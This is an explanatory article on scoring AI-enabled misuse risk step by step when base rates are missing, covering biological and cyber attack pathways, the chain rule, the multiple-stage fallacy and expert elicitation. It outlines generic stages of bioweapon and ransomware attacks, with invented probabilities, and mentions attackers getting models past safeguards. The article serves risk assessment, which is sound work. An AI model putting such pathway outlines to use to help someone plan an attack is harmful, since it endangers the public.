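# Scoring AI-enabled misuse pathways step by step when base rates are unobserved

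## What stepwise scoring is and why base rates are missing

Stepwise scoring estimates how likely a harm is when it has happened too rarely to calculate a rate from past cases. An assessor splits the route to the harm into an ordered series of events, asks experts how likely each event is, and combines their answers into one score for the whole route. Governments have used this method since the 1990s to judge whether imported animals or meat could bring in a disease. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI misuse, where a person uses an AI system to help cause harm, such as a cyberattack or the deliberate spread of a disease.

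Stepwise scoring is in demand because some decisions must be made before there is a record of attacks to learn from. An AI company has to choose a model's safeguards before release, and the evidence often leaves the choice open. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. OpenAI stated in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, but it treated the model as if it could. Anthropic wrote in April 2026, in the document it published with Claude Opus 4.7, that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Neither company knew how often people with access to such a model attempt an attack and succeed, which would have settled the question.

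### The basic terms

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international standards on product safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI, together with an older one by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who define a risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Likelihood is the probability that the scenario occurs. It needs a unit, since 1 per cent per attempt and 1 per cent per year are different claims. Severity is the size of the harm if the scenario occurs, measured in deaths, injuries or money.

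Stepwise scoring assigns separate scores to events in a pathway, which is an ordered set of events leading from an actor's intention to a defined harm. Each scored event is called a step. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) divides a biological attack into five steps: forming the idea, acquiring materials, producing the agent, turning it into a weapon, and delivering it.

A base rate is the observed frequency of an event in a defined population and period, such as the number of house fires per thousand homes in a city last year. Baseline risk, by contrast, is the estimated risk without AI assistance. A good base rate can supply the baseline, but without a base rate, the baseline is a judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines the baseline as negligible or no use of AI. OpenAI's threshold instead uses the tools available in 2021 as the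 baseline, so a baseline may also need a date.

Uplift is the change that AI assistance causes in a step's probability or in the number of attempts. The baseline without AI has to include whatever else the actor could use. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that a model that reliably gives dangerous instructions adds little if a simple web search gives them too. Walsh makes the comparison by pairing a scenario with AI and one without. AI raises the risk when either the probability or the consequence is higher in the AI scenario and the other does not fall enough to offset the increase.

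### The chain rule

The arithmetic behind stepwise scoring is the chain rule of probability. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose a traveller has to change trains. Her first train is punctual on 80 days out of 100, and she makes the connection on 72 of those 80 days. The probability that she makes it, given a punctual first train, is 72/80, or 0.9, and the probability that both things happen is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Suppose she also makes the connection on 3 of the 20 days when the first train is late, because the second is late too. She then makes it on 75 days out of 100 overall. Multiplying 0.8 by this overall probability of 0.75, instead of the conditional probability of 0.9, would give 0.60, which is too low.

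The same rule applies to longer pathways. The probability of completing a pathway of k steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the probability of that step given that every earlier step has succeeded. Anterola and colleagues stress that this formula is exact, not an approximation. The numbers that go into it may still be guesses.

Splitting a pathway into steps helps because the parts can be easier to judge than the whole. An expert with no view on the yearly chance of a biological attack may have a reasoned view on whether someone with a given training could complete one laboratory stage. The product of the step probabilities still covers only a single attempt. To reach a yearly figure, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. If, to invent some figures, there were 10 attempts a year, a success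 probability of 0.01 and 200 casualties per success, the expected harm would be 20 casualties a year. AI could raise that total by making attempts more likely to succeed or more common, which is why the definition of uplift covers both.

### Why no one can read the rates off a record

Few biological attacks have been recorded. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a risk assessment that lists 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Of the 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused deaths, killing five people. They write that there is no historical record of catastrophic attacks.

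An empty record is also consistent with very different attack rates. If the chance of an attack were 2 per cent a year, the probability of 50 years without one would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the chance were one-twentieth of that, 0.1 per cent a year, the probability would be about 95 per cent.

When there are past events to count, the total depends on how they are defined. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, found 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, about four a year, with 19 deaths in all. *From pandemics to preparedness*, an article on biosecurity, reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019, or about two every three years. Part of this sixfold difference in annual rates arises because Tin and colleagues used a database that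 includes planned and threatened violence, and they counted most toxins as biological agents. Four of their 123 events involved sewage. Neither total gives the base rate of a sophisticated attack on a civilian population.

People who plan attacks hide them, which leaves the record incomplete and can also bias it. Goldstein and Sastry warn that the undetected cases may differ systematically from the detected ones. They draw on research into databases of cyber incidents, where collecting more public cases can make the bias worse if the private cases differ from the public ones. The database that Tin and colleagues used relies entirely on public sources, so it probably over-represents countries with a well-established press and misses events where governments restrict reporting.

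Failed attempts matter for a different reason, since they belong in the denominator of the success probability. Ten known successes could come from ten attempts or a thousand, a hundredfold difference in that probability. Some databases try to capture failures. START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database*, built by a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, holds 517 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events from 1990 to 2016, including failed attempts, plots and early-stage plots as well as attacks. But nobody can know how many plots were dropped before anyone noticed. This gap is serious because the Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center (2025), a research centre at the same university, concludes that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. The centre also finds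 that sophisticated pursuit or use of biological agents is extremely uncommon, and that the known instances are crimes involving insiders. The database behind the figure of 123 leaves out purely criminal events, so it may be missing the cases closest to the feared harm.

Even a complete record would describe people who have since changed their methods. Goldstein and Sastry recount that United States analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. Past rates are no safer a guide than past methods. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 cases of actual or possible biological warfare by states in the 85 years from 1915, which gives roughly a 20 per cent chance per year. They halved that figure in their own estimate because many of the cases occurred during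 wars between great powers, which are rare, and most came before the treaty that bans such weapons. The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on judgement and changes the estimate by a factor of two, even though there were past events to count.

Finally, AI systems are newer than most of the record. The data that Tin and colleagues analysed stop in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can inform a baseline but contain nothing about uplift from chatbots. Later data add little so far. Binder (2025) lists 593 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events by non-state actors through 2024, only 28 more than the 565 that Tin and colleagues counted through 2020, though revisions to older entries may hide part of the change. New models also keep arriving, and a group that had no use for one generation may adopt the next.

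### Biological and cyber misuse

These gaps are much wider in biology than in computer crime. Anterola and colleagues find that none of their three terms is observable for biological attacks. There have been almost no sophisticated attempts, no one has observed a full pathway succeeding, and the casualty figure is hypothetical. Their step probabilities are therefore structured expert opinion, and there are no outcomes against which to correct them. They judge the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

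Cyber misuse leaves traces. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Security researchers also keep public catalogues of software flaws, and companies file breach reports. Testers can run an AI system on a practice network and count how many stages of an attack it completes.

The cyber record is also incomplete. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound and use an estimate of global damage of about 500 billion dollars a year, thirty times as much, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. They also describe the attack volumes and success probabilities in their cyber calculation as illustrative values they chose themselves. The advantage of cyber is more that today's numbers can be checked against new incidents and corrected than that they are already accurate.

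Incident reports seldom show what part AI played in a crime. A victim can report the sum lost and perhaps how the intruder got in, but usually cannot tell whether a language model wrote the message or the code. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws its baseline from threat intelligence, historical case studies and expert review, but bases its estimates of AI uplift on a study with nine cybersecurity experts. Even cyber assessors, who can use recorded incidents to help set the baseline, rely on judgement to estimate uplift.

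### Where the method comes from

The verbal form of stepwise scoring developed in animal health. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on health measures in trade, members must base import restrictions on a risk assessment, using methods developed by the World Organisation for Animal Health. Under that organisation's framework, assessors consider whether the disease arrives with the import (entry), whether local animals come into contact with it (exposure), and what follows if they do (consequence). Data on a given disease, product and country of origin are often scarce, and during an outbreak there is little time to gather more. Assessors therefore began scoring each step in words such as "negligible", "low", "medium" and "high", and many used lookup tables to combine the scores.

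The main survey of this practice is *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health*, by Horigan, Simons and colleagues (2023). They searched two databases of scientific literature in September 2022 and kept 56 articles, 15 of them reviews and 41 case studies, the earliest from 1993. Twenty-three of the articles cover entry, exposure and consequence together, and 14 stop at entry. The survey leaves out unpublished work. Horigan and colleagues guess, with no way to check, that 70 to 80 per cent of the verbal assessments that governments commission are never published. In the published work, they found no generally accepted method for combining step scores, even after three decades of use.

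Misuse also differs from disease because a person may look for another route when controls tighten, which a virus in a consignment of meat does not do. A pathway that an assessor drew up last year can then be the wrong one. The animal-health literature had no reason to address this kind of adaptation.

The best-known model for the numerical form of stepwise scoring is probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers start from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails (an event tree). They also work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it (a fault tree). Touzet and colleagues propose adapting both methods to AI. Pumps and valves have test and maintenance records, so engineers can often measure the probability of a step even though they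 can't measure that of the accident. The steps of a misuse pathway rarely have such records, which limits how well the methods transfer. Touzet and colleagues add that none of the five industries they compared, including nuclear power, relies on probabilities alone. All five also require firm guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable.

### The order of work

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps, from choosing scenarios to producing an aggregate risk estimate. An assessment meant to support a decision has to go further, and has seven stages. The assessor defines the harm, the actor and the period, then splits the pathway into steps and marks which of them depend on others. Experts score the steps, and the assessor combines the scores by a rule chosen beforehand. The pathway is scored twice, without AI and with it, and the difference between the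 two results is the estimate of what AI adds. The assessor then tests how much the result changes when the experts, the wording or the combining rule change. The last stage is to compare the score with a level of acceptable risk and decide whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back.

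## Breaking a pathway into steps and marking how they depend on each other

### Fixing the scenario

"AI-enabled cybercrime" is too broad to score step by step, because the first step for a teenager guessing passwords is a different event from the first step for an intelligence agency. An assessor has to name an actor, a target and a harm before listing any steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine scenarios, each defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. It ranks actors on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, and it groups targets by what makes them attractive or vulnerable, so banks and hospitals fall into one class and power and water plants into another. In one scenario, a group in the middle of the scale breaks into a small business through its internet-facing software and extorts money from it.

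The choice of scenarios also limits how far the results generalise. The researchers favoured historically common attacks, dropped unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists against critical infrastructure, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That last rule suits a study of uplift, but it makes an average over the nine scenarios a poor guide to cybercrime as a whole. Favouring common attacks also makes the set less likely to include attacks that AI has newly made possible.

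The harm needs to be defined with the same precision. Walsh points out that a more dangerous biological agent causes more severe disease but may be harder to acquire, which lowers the chance of completing the attack. If the scenario doesn't specify the agent, experts may picture one that is easy to acquire when they score acquisition and a more dangerous one when they score the harm, so their combined answer would not describe any single attack.

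The assessor next has to set the period and the unit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* calculates a yearly loss as Anterola and colleagues do, but it derives the number of attempts from the number of actors and how often each one tries. The researchers split only the success probability into steps, and that probability is per attempt, so the assessor has to say when an attempt begins. Suppose 100 groups a year start looking for a victim, 40 of them get as far as trying to break in, and 2 succeed. The success rate is 2 per cent if an attempt begins with the search and 5 per cent if it begins with the break-in. An assessor who applies the 5 per cent rate to all 100 groups gets five successes a year instead of two.

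### A biological chain

Besides its five-step division of a biological attack, Walsh's paper includes a six-step chain from the researchers Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson. Walsh rates each step on the time, cost, knowledge and resources it requires and on the safeguards against it, then states its probability of success in words.

| Step | What happens | Walsh's rating of success |
|---|---|---|
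| Insight | Someone forms the intention to do harm | High |
| Idea | The actor chooses a means and makes a plan | High |
| Sequence | The actor obtains biological data | High |
| Biosystem | The actor creates the physical pathogen | Low |
| Testing | The actor checks whether it harms living things | Low |
| Dispersal | The actor releases it | Medium |

The ratings are Walsh's judgement, and the paper warns against treating them as authoritative. Even so, Walsh concludes that AI assistance with the last three steps may matter more than assistance with the first three, and arithmetic supports this. If "high" meant 0.9 and "low" meant 0.1, making a high step certain would raise the chance of completing the chain by a ninth, while raising a low step from 0.1 to 0.2 would double it. Testing whether a chatbot can help with planning may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of an attack. *The Reality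 of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise recommends analysing the whole chain and how AI tools affect its stages.

Two of the six steps, insight and testing, fit awkwardly into a chain of events that must all succeed. Very few people intend to commit a biological attack, so rating the insight step "high" makes sense only if the scenario already assumes someone bent on harm. The number of such people belongs in the estimate of how many attempts occur. An actor might also skip testing. Walsh notes that a scenario may leave out some steps of the chain, which can change both the chance of success and the consequences. If an assessor treats an optional step as required and gives it a low score, the total will be too low.

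Walsh also uses the same steps for the scenarios with and without AI, reasoning that AI tools in early 2024 could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. This assumption will not hold indefinitely, so an assessor has to recheck it for each new generation of models. If AI removes a step, that step should be dropped from the chain with AI but kept in the baseline.

### Cyber stages from ATT&CK

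For cyberattacks, assessors can start from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruder behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. It distinguishes tactics, an intruder's objectives (such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another), from techniques, the methods for achieving them. The version used in *Toward Quantitative Modeling* has 14 tactics.

The researchers first considered mapping in detail the possible attacks on one typical network. They decided against this because a single network can't represent thousands of different ones, data at that level of detail are sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many judgements. ATT&CK tactics are coarser and apply to any network.

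The list still needs editing before it can serve as a chain, because intruders don't always follow the catalogue's order and may repeat some tactics and skip others. For each scenario, the researchers kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes set the probability of success for reconnaissance and preparation at 100 per cent and counted failures there as attempts that never began. They also sometimes left out the evasion of defences, because experts had already allowed for it when they scored the other steps, and scoring it again would count it twice. For example, if an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of staying undetected while moving through a network, and the score for moving already reflects that, a separate evasion step at 50 per cent would wrongly halve the overall probability of success.

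Repeated uses of the same tactic are also not independent. An intruder may have to move between machines five times, but a method that worked once will often work again. The researchers asked for one probability covering every use of a tactic in the attack. They also treated each tactic as either a success or a failure, which ignores partial success, such as copying only half of the files. They accept these simplifications because a finer model would need more estimates than experts could give.

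### Required steps and alternative routes

Steps in a pathway can relate to each other in two basic ways. Either all of them must succeed, as when a burglar has to get into a house and then open the safe, or any one is enough, as when the burglar can get in through the door or a window. The door and the window are alternative routes, which are different ways of completing the same step.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* marks these relations with three labels. AND means the attacker needs every technique in the group. OR means one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE also means one is enough, but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt alerts the victim. The difference between OR and CHOICE affects the score. If a burglar can force a certain door 30 per cent of the time and a certain window 20 per cent of the time, his chance of getting in is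 at best 30 per cent when he can try only one. It is usually higher when he can try both, by an amount that depends on how often both would give way on the same night.

Assessors also need to mark what each score assumes. Experts score a conditional step on the assumption that every earlier step has succeeded. They score an independent step without assuming that another has occurred, and its score can raise the combined score. The door and the window are independent steps in this sense. The label is looser than statistical independence, which also requires that success at one step leaves the probability of success at the other unchanged. The door and the window may not meet that requirement, because a house with a cheap lock on the door may well have one on the window.

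### A running example

The following sections use one example with invented numbers, an attempt to extort money from a mid-sized firm. The actor is a criminal group working without AI assistance, the harm is a ransom payment, and the unit is one attempt against one firm. The group can get in by deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in the firm's internet-facing software. It then has to spread through the network, disrupt the firm's operations and persuade the firm to pay.

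| Step | What the score assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access through an employee | The attempt has begun | 0.3 |
| Initial access through a software flaw | The attempt has begun | 0.2 |
| Spread | The group has access by either route | 0.4 |
| Disruption | The group has spread | 0.5 |
| Payment | The group has disrupted operations | 0.5 |

The two access routes are alternatives, and the group can try both in the same attempt. For simplicity, the example assumes they are statistically independent. The other three steps are conditional, and all must succeed.

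The length of the chain depends on how the assessor defines harm. A firm that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of production. If the assessor counted that loss as the harm, the pathway would end at disruption, and its probability would double because the table's final factor of 0.5 would no longer apply.

### Why earlier success changes later scores

The score for spread in this example will usually be higher than an average group's chance of spreading through an average network, because groups that get in tend to be more skilled than the average group that tries, and the firms they get into tend to be worse defended. An expert who pictures the average group and the average firm at every step will usually give scores that are too low.

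Suppose an attack has three steps. Of the actors who attempt it, 10 per cent are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9. The other 90 per cent are unskilled and pass each step with probability 0.1. Averaged over all actors, the chance of passing any one step is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Multiplying this average across the three steps gives 0.18³, or about 0.006.

Following 10,000 actors through the steps gives a different answer.

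| Stage | Skilled actors left | Unskilled actors left | Share of the remaining actors who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 9,000 | |
| After step 1 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 of 10,000, or 0.18 |
| After step 2 | 810 | 90 | 900 of 1,800, or 0.50 |
| After step 3 | 729 | 9 | 738 of 900, or 0.82 |

The true probability of completing the attack is 738 in 10,000, or about 0.074, which is more than twelve times the figure from the averages. Each step removed most of the remaining unskilled actors, so the average skill of those left rose even though no actor became more capable. The conditional probabilities of 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82 account for this, so multiplying them gives the true probability.

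In this case, the assessor could remove the problem by scoring skilled and unskilled actors separately. Within each group, the probability of each step would not depend on earlier steps, so multiplying the step probabilities would give 0.729 for the skilled group and 0.001 for the unskilled. Weighting these by 10 and 90 per cent gives 0.074 again. This is a good reason to define actors by capability, as the five-level cyber scale does. Actors within a level still differ, so some dependence remains.

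The wording of the question to experts also matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* asks them to assume only that the previous step succeeded. It argues that this gives the same result as assuming success at every earlier step, since a failure anywhere defeats the whole attack. This works if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the attacker also completed every step before it. Taken literally, the phrase leaves out whether those earlier steps succeeded. If the 10,000 actors could try step 2 even after failing step 1, those who passed step 2 would be 900 skilled and 900 unskilled actors, and their chance at step 3 would be 0.5 instead of 0.82. The product would be 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.045. It is safer to ask experts to assume that the actor has completed every earlier step.

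### Shared causes

Skill and the AI model are both shared causes, meaning conditions that affect several steps at once. If the same model helps an attacker write a deceptive message, search a network and prepare the ransom demand, then whatever makes it useful for one of these tasks probably makes it useful for the others. If something blocks the model, such as a safeguard the attacker can't get around, the attacker loses its help with all three tasks.

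Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all attackers get a model to cooperate and pass each of three steps with probability 0.6, while the other half pass each step with probability 0.2. The average per step is 0.4, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.064 probability of passing all three. Scoring the two groups separately gives 0.216 and 0.008, which average to 0.112. An assessor who estimated AI's help one step at a time, and spread the safeguard's effect evenly over the steps, would therefore understate the probability by more than 40 per cent.

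The remedy is to draw the shared cause as a separate item with an arrow to each step it affects. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The AI system's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is at the top, and experts estimate each step for a given level of that score. This captures the dependence that comes from AI capability but not from other causes. For example, a firm that neglects software updates may also neglect its backups, and the benchmark score doesn't measure either.

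Some dependence works in the opposite direction. An intruder who breaks in clumsily may set off an alarm that makes every later step harder. A group that spends most of a fixed budget on getting in has less left for later steps. In these cases the conditional score for a later step can be lower than its average score, so an assessor shouldn't just raise all the later scores as a precaution, but has to tell the experts how the actor reached each step.

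### How many steps to use

A pathway has no natural number of steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, first outlines the biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear case in three parts (a model with dangerous capabilities, the release of an agent, and mass injury and death), then maps it in more detail. Walsh's two chains have five and six steps. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes a step for obtaining research funding, which Walsh's chains lack, and puts production and weaponisation under one heading, while Walsh's five-step chain separates them.

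Redrawing a chain can change the ratings as well. In Walsh's six-step version, obtaining biological data has a high chance of success. The five-step version has an acquisition step in a similar position, with the same ratings for time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards, but a low chance of success. The five-step table describes an unskilled actor, which may explain the change. Two assessors who used different versions without noticing the difference would disagree about the step, and could easily think they were disagreeing about biology.

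Even a standard catalogue can change how it divides an attack into steps. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release of ATT&CK split the tactic of evading defences into two, stealth and the impairment of defences, which brought the total to 15 tactics. The October release also has 15. The split did not add an obstacle for attackers, but it can change an estimate if an assessor lists both new tactics as required steps. If an expert had given the old tactic a probability of 0.5, they would have to give each new one about 0.7 to keep the combined probability the same. If they give each 0.5, the estimate falls by half.

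*Toward Quantitative Modeling* sensibly splits a tactic into techniques when AI ability differs measurably between them, and leaves it whole when it almost always succeeds or when nobody knows how the actor would go about it. More detail takes more expert time. The small-business ransomware scenario has ten factors, and the researchers wanted an estimate of each at five levels of AI capability. That makes 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written reason. To save effort, they didn't ask about any factor whose baseline probability was 85 per cent or more.

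### The multiple-stage fallacy

The number of steps matters because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Ten steps at 0.5 each give an overall probability of about 0.001. For the overall probability to be 0.5, the ten steps must average about 0.93, and an expert may feel overconfident giving that answer ten times in a row. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy when someone lists many stages that must all occur, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number for something that was not so unlikely.

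Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the standard example, a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early free-for-all to an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives 1.6 per cent, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

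The later stages are better evidence that the forecast was unreasonable than the outcome alone, because events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put that chance at 75 per cent. Arbital argues that when Silver estimated the last two stages, he probably pictured Trump as he was in August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times.

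Silver did pose the question in conditional form. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his reasoning that if Trump got that far, the party would go to great lengths to stop a candidate it considered unreliable and unelectable. But four victories would have been evidence about how electable Trump was and how much power the party had to stop him. Experts may not change their picture of the actor just because a question includes "given earlier success". An expert scoring a misuse pathway could make the same mistake by still imagining the amateur who started out when scoring the delivery step, which almost no amateur would reach.

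Arbital adds that stages may be optional. For example, Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a contested convention, never took place. Someone who wants the total to be small also has an incentive to keep adding stages.

Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all, and he had criticised Kaufman's staged estimate of the chance that a person frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw no serious alternative route to revival, and that he wanted the answer to be high. He concedes that it is hard to fully imagine a world where the earlier stages have succeeded, and that his first version contained so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone had a 75 per cent chance of causing failure.

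Kaufman has the stronger argument about the method in general, because the chain rule holds for any number of steps and the errors all lie in the numbers people put into it. But Yudkowsky is right that those errors tend to make the final estimate too low. In misuse assessments, adding steps may therefore look thorough while making an attack seem less likely than it is. An assessor can check for this by working backwards from an overall estimate. If an expert thinks a ten-step attack has about a 10 per cent chance of success, their step scores should average about 0.79. If the scores average 0.5, either the overall estimate or the step scores must change.

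### The opposite error

Listing more alternative routes tends to push an estimate up. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. If people give every route a small but noticeable probability, a long enough list can make almost any harm look likely.

Psychologists found the underlying effect decades earlier. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent of failures in the last category, "all other problems". Others saw a diagram without several of the main branches. They should have put about 47 per cent in that category, since it now included the missing causes, but on average they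 put only 14 per cent there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Presenting one branch as two also made people assign it more failures in total.

Support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general explanation. It holds that people judge a description of an event, not the event itself, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. In one experiment, students estimated that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Other students' separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent.

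A higher total is sometimes more accurate. About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the detailed list brought the students' estimates for natural causes closer to the truth. But listing causes in detail also raised their estimates for unnatural causes, which were already too high. Similarly, an assessor who lists only one route into a firm will probably miss attacks that use another, but listing twenty may inflate the total. The experiments don't establish how many routes to list, but they suggest that an assessor comparing two pathways should describe both in similar detail. Otherwise, the one with the longer list may look more dangerous for that reason alone.

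### Whether decomposition improves judgement

Experiments on splitting a judgement into parts have had mixed results. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies in which people estimated a quantity either directly or by multiplying estimates of its parts. Splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on the other six. New experiments with 280 people showed the same pattern, and for less extreme quantities splitting often made the answers worse. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked people for ranges of possible values as well as best guesses, and found no significant benefit from splitting.

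Decomposition helped when the quantity being estimated was extreme and uncertain, as the probability of a biological attack is. But the quantities in these experiments had known answers, and people could estimate the parts without imagining that an opponent had already overcome several obstacles. Having to imagine this is the hard part of scoring a misuse pathway, and the experiments did not test it.

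Kaufman supports estimating step by step with an example from business. Companies often predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating what share will pass each stage on the way to a purchase. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he cites no study. A company can also count how many visitors reach each stage and quickly correct a bad guess, which an assessor of biological misuse can't do.

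Splitting a pathway into steps helps experts find where they disagree, even if the total estimate is wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* gives this as a reason to publish detailed numbers despite their uncertainty. Suppose two experts put the chance of a successful attack at 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Those totals don't show where the experts differ, but step scores may show that they disagree only about how easily an intruder can spread through a network. They can then look for evidence on that step.

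## Getting step scores from experts

### Scales in words and scales with numbers

Experts need a scale before they can score a step, and in animal health the usual scale uses only words. Horigan and colleagues found that assessments used four to seven levels, most often with definitions that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published in 2006. On that scale, "low" means "rare but could occur", "medium" means "occurs regularly", and "high" means the event occurs often or very often.

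These definitions don't specify a probability. One expert may take "rare but could occur" to mean one time in ten and another one time in a thousand, and nobody would notice the disagreement because their scores would be identical. The wording also mixes the frequency of repeated events with the chance of a single one, as EFSA itself pointed out in 2012. Suppose a step succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. The step then succeeds regularly, about once a week, but any one attempt will probably fail. Two experts who agree on these figures could still score the step differently, one as "medium" and the other as "low".

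An anchored scale ties each word to a stated range of probability. Horigan and colleagues give the example of a British scheme for non-native species, which rates the chance that a species will enter the country or establish itself there within five years. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10 per cent, "unlikely" 10 to 33 per cent, "moderately likely" 33 to 66 per cent, "likely" 66 to 90 per cent, and "very likely" above 90 per cent. An expert who uses this scale makes a claim that colleagues can dispute. An assessor who adapts it for misuse also has to replace the five-year period, since step scores usually refer to a single attempt.

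### Crowding at the bottom of the scale

The British scheme uses a single term for every probability below 10 per cent, and many of the probabilities in misuse assessments fall in that range. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, the median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if language models had gained several new capabilities. Over five years, these figures come to about 1.5 and 7 per cent. The scheme rates both as "very unlikely", so a fivefold rise in the yearly risk would leave the score unchanged.

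Scores for single steps bunch together at the bottom of the scale less than scores for whole pathways do, because some steps are easy, such as three of the six in Walsh's chain. The hardest steps still score at the bottom.

Logarithmic bands spread out the low end of the scale because the top of each band is a fixed multiple of its bottom, often ten times.

| Probability | British scheme | Bands a factor of ten wide |
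|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Very unlikely | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| 0.5% | Very unlikely | 0.1 to 1% |
| 5% | Very unlikely | 1 to 10% |
| 50% | Moderately likely | 10 to 100% |
| 95% | Very likely | 10 to 100% |

The logarithmic scale separates the first three probabilities and merges the last two. This usually suits a chain of required steps, because the assessor multiplies the step probabilities, so an error in one step changes the product by the ratio of the wrong probability to the right one. Mistaking 0.05 per cent for 5 per cent changes the product a hundredfold, while mistaking 50 per cent for 95 per cent less than doubles it. If several steps fall in the top band, the assessor can divide that band further.

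Adding levels at the bottom of the scale also makes scoring harder for experts. Horigan and colleagues describe a ten-point scale with words such as "null", "nearly null" and "minute", which proved hard to define precisely. They also cite a worry that the choice between "low", "very low" and "extremely low" can be arbitrary. Defining the levels with numbers makes them precise, but it doesn't give experts the experience to tell a 1-in-1,000 event from a 1-in-10,000 event, so an expert may need to choose two adjacent bands instead of one. For AI risks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to use coarse bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities.

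### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological attack run from start to finish, so no one is an expert on the whole pathway, but many people know part of it. A laboratory scientist knows how often trained staff fail at a difficult procedure, and a police investigator knows how plotters behaved before their arrest. But they may not know how a beginner with a chatbot would fare, which is often what the assessor needs to know.

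*A Methodology* uses one group of experts for the whole pathway, rather than different specialists for different steps, because working out one estimate often helps with the others. This means some experts score steps they know little about. If they mark those steps, the assessor can at least check whether the specialists' scores differ from everyone else's.

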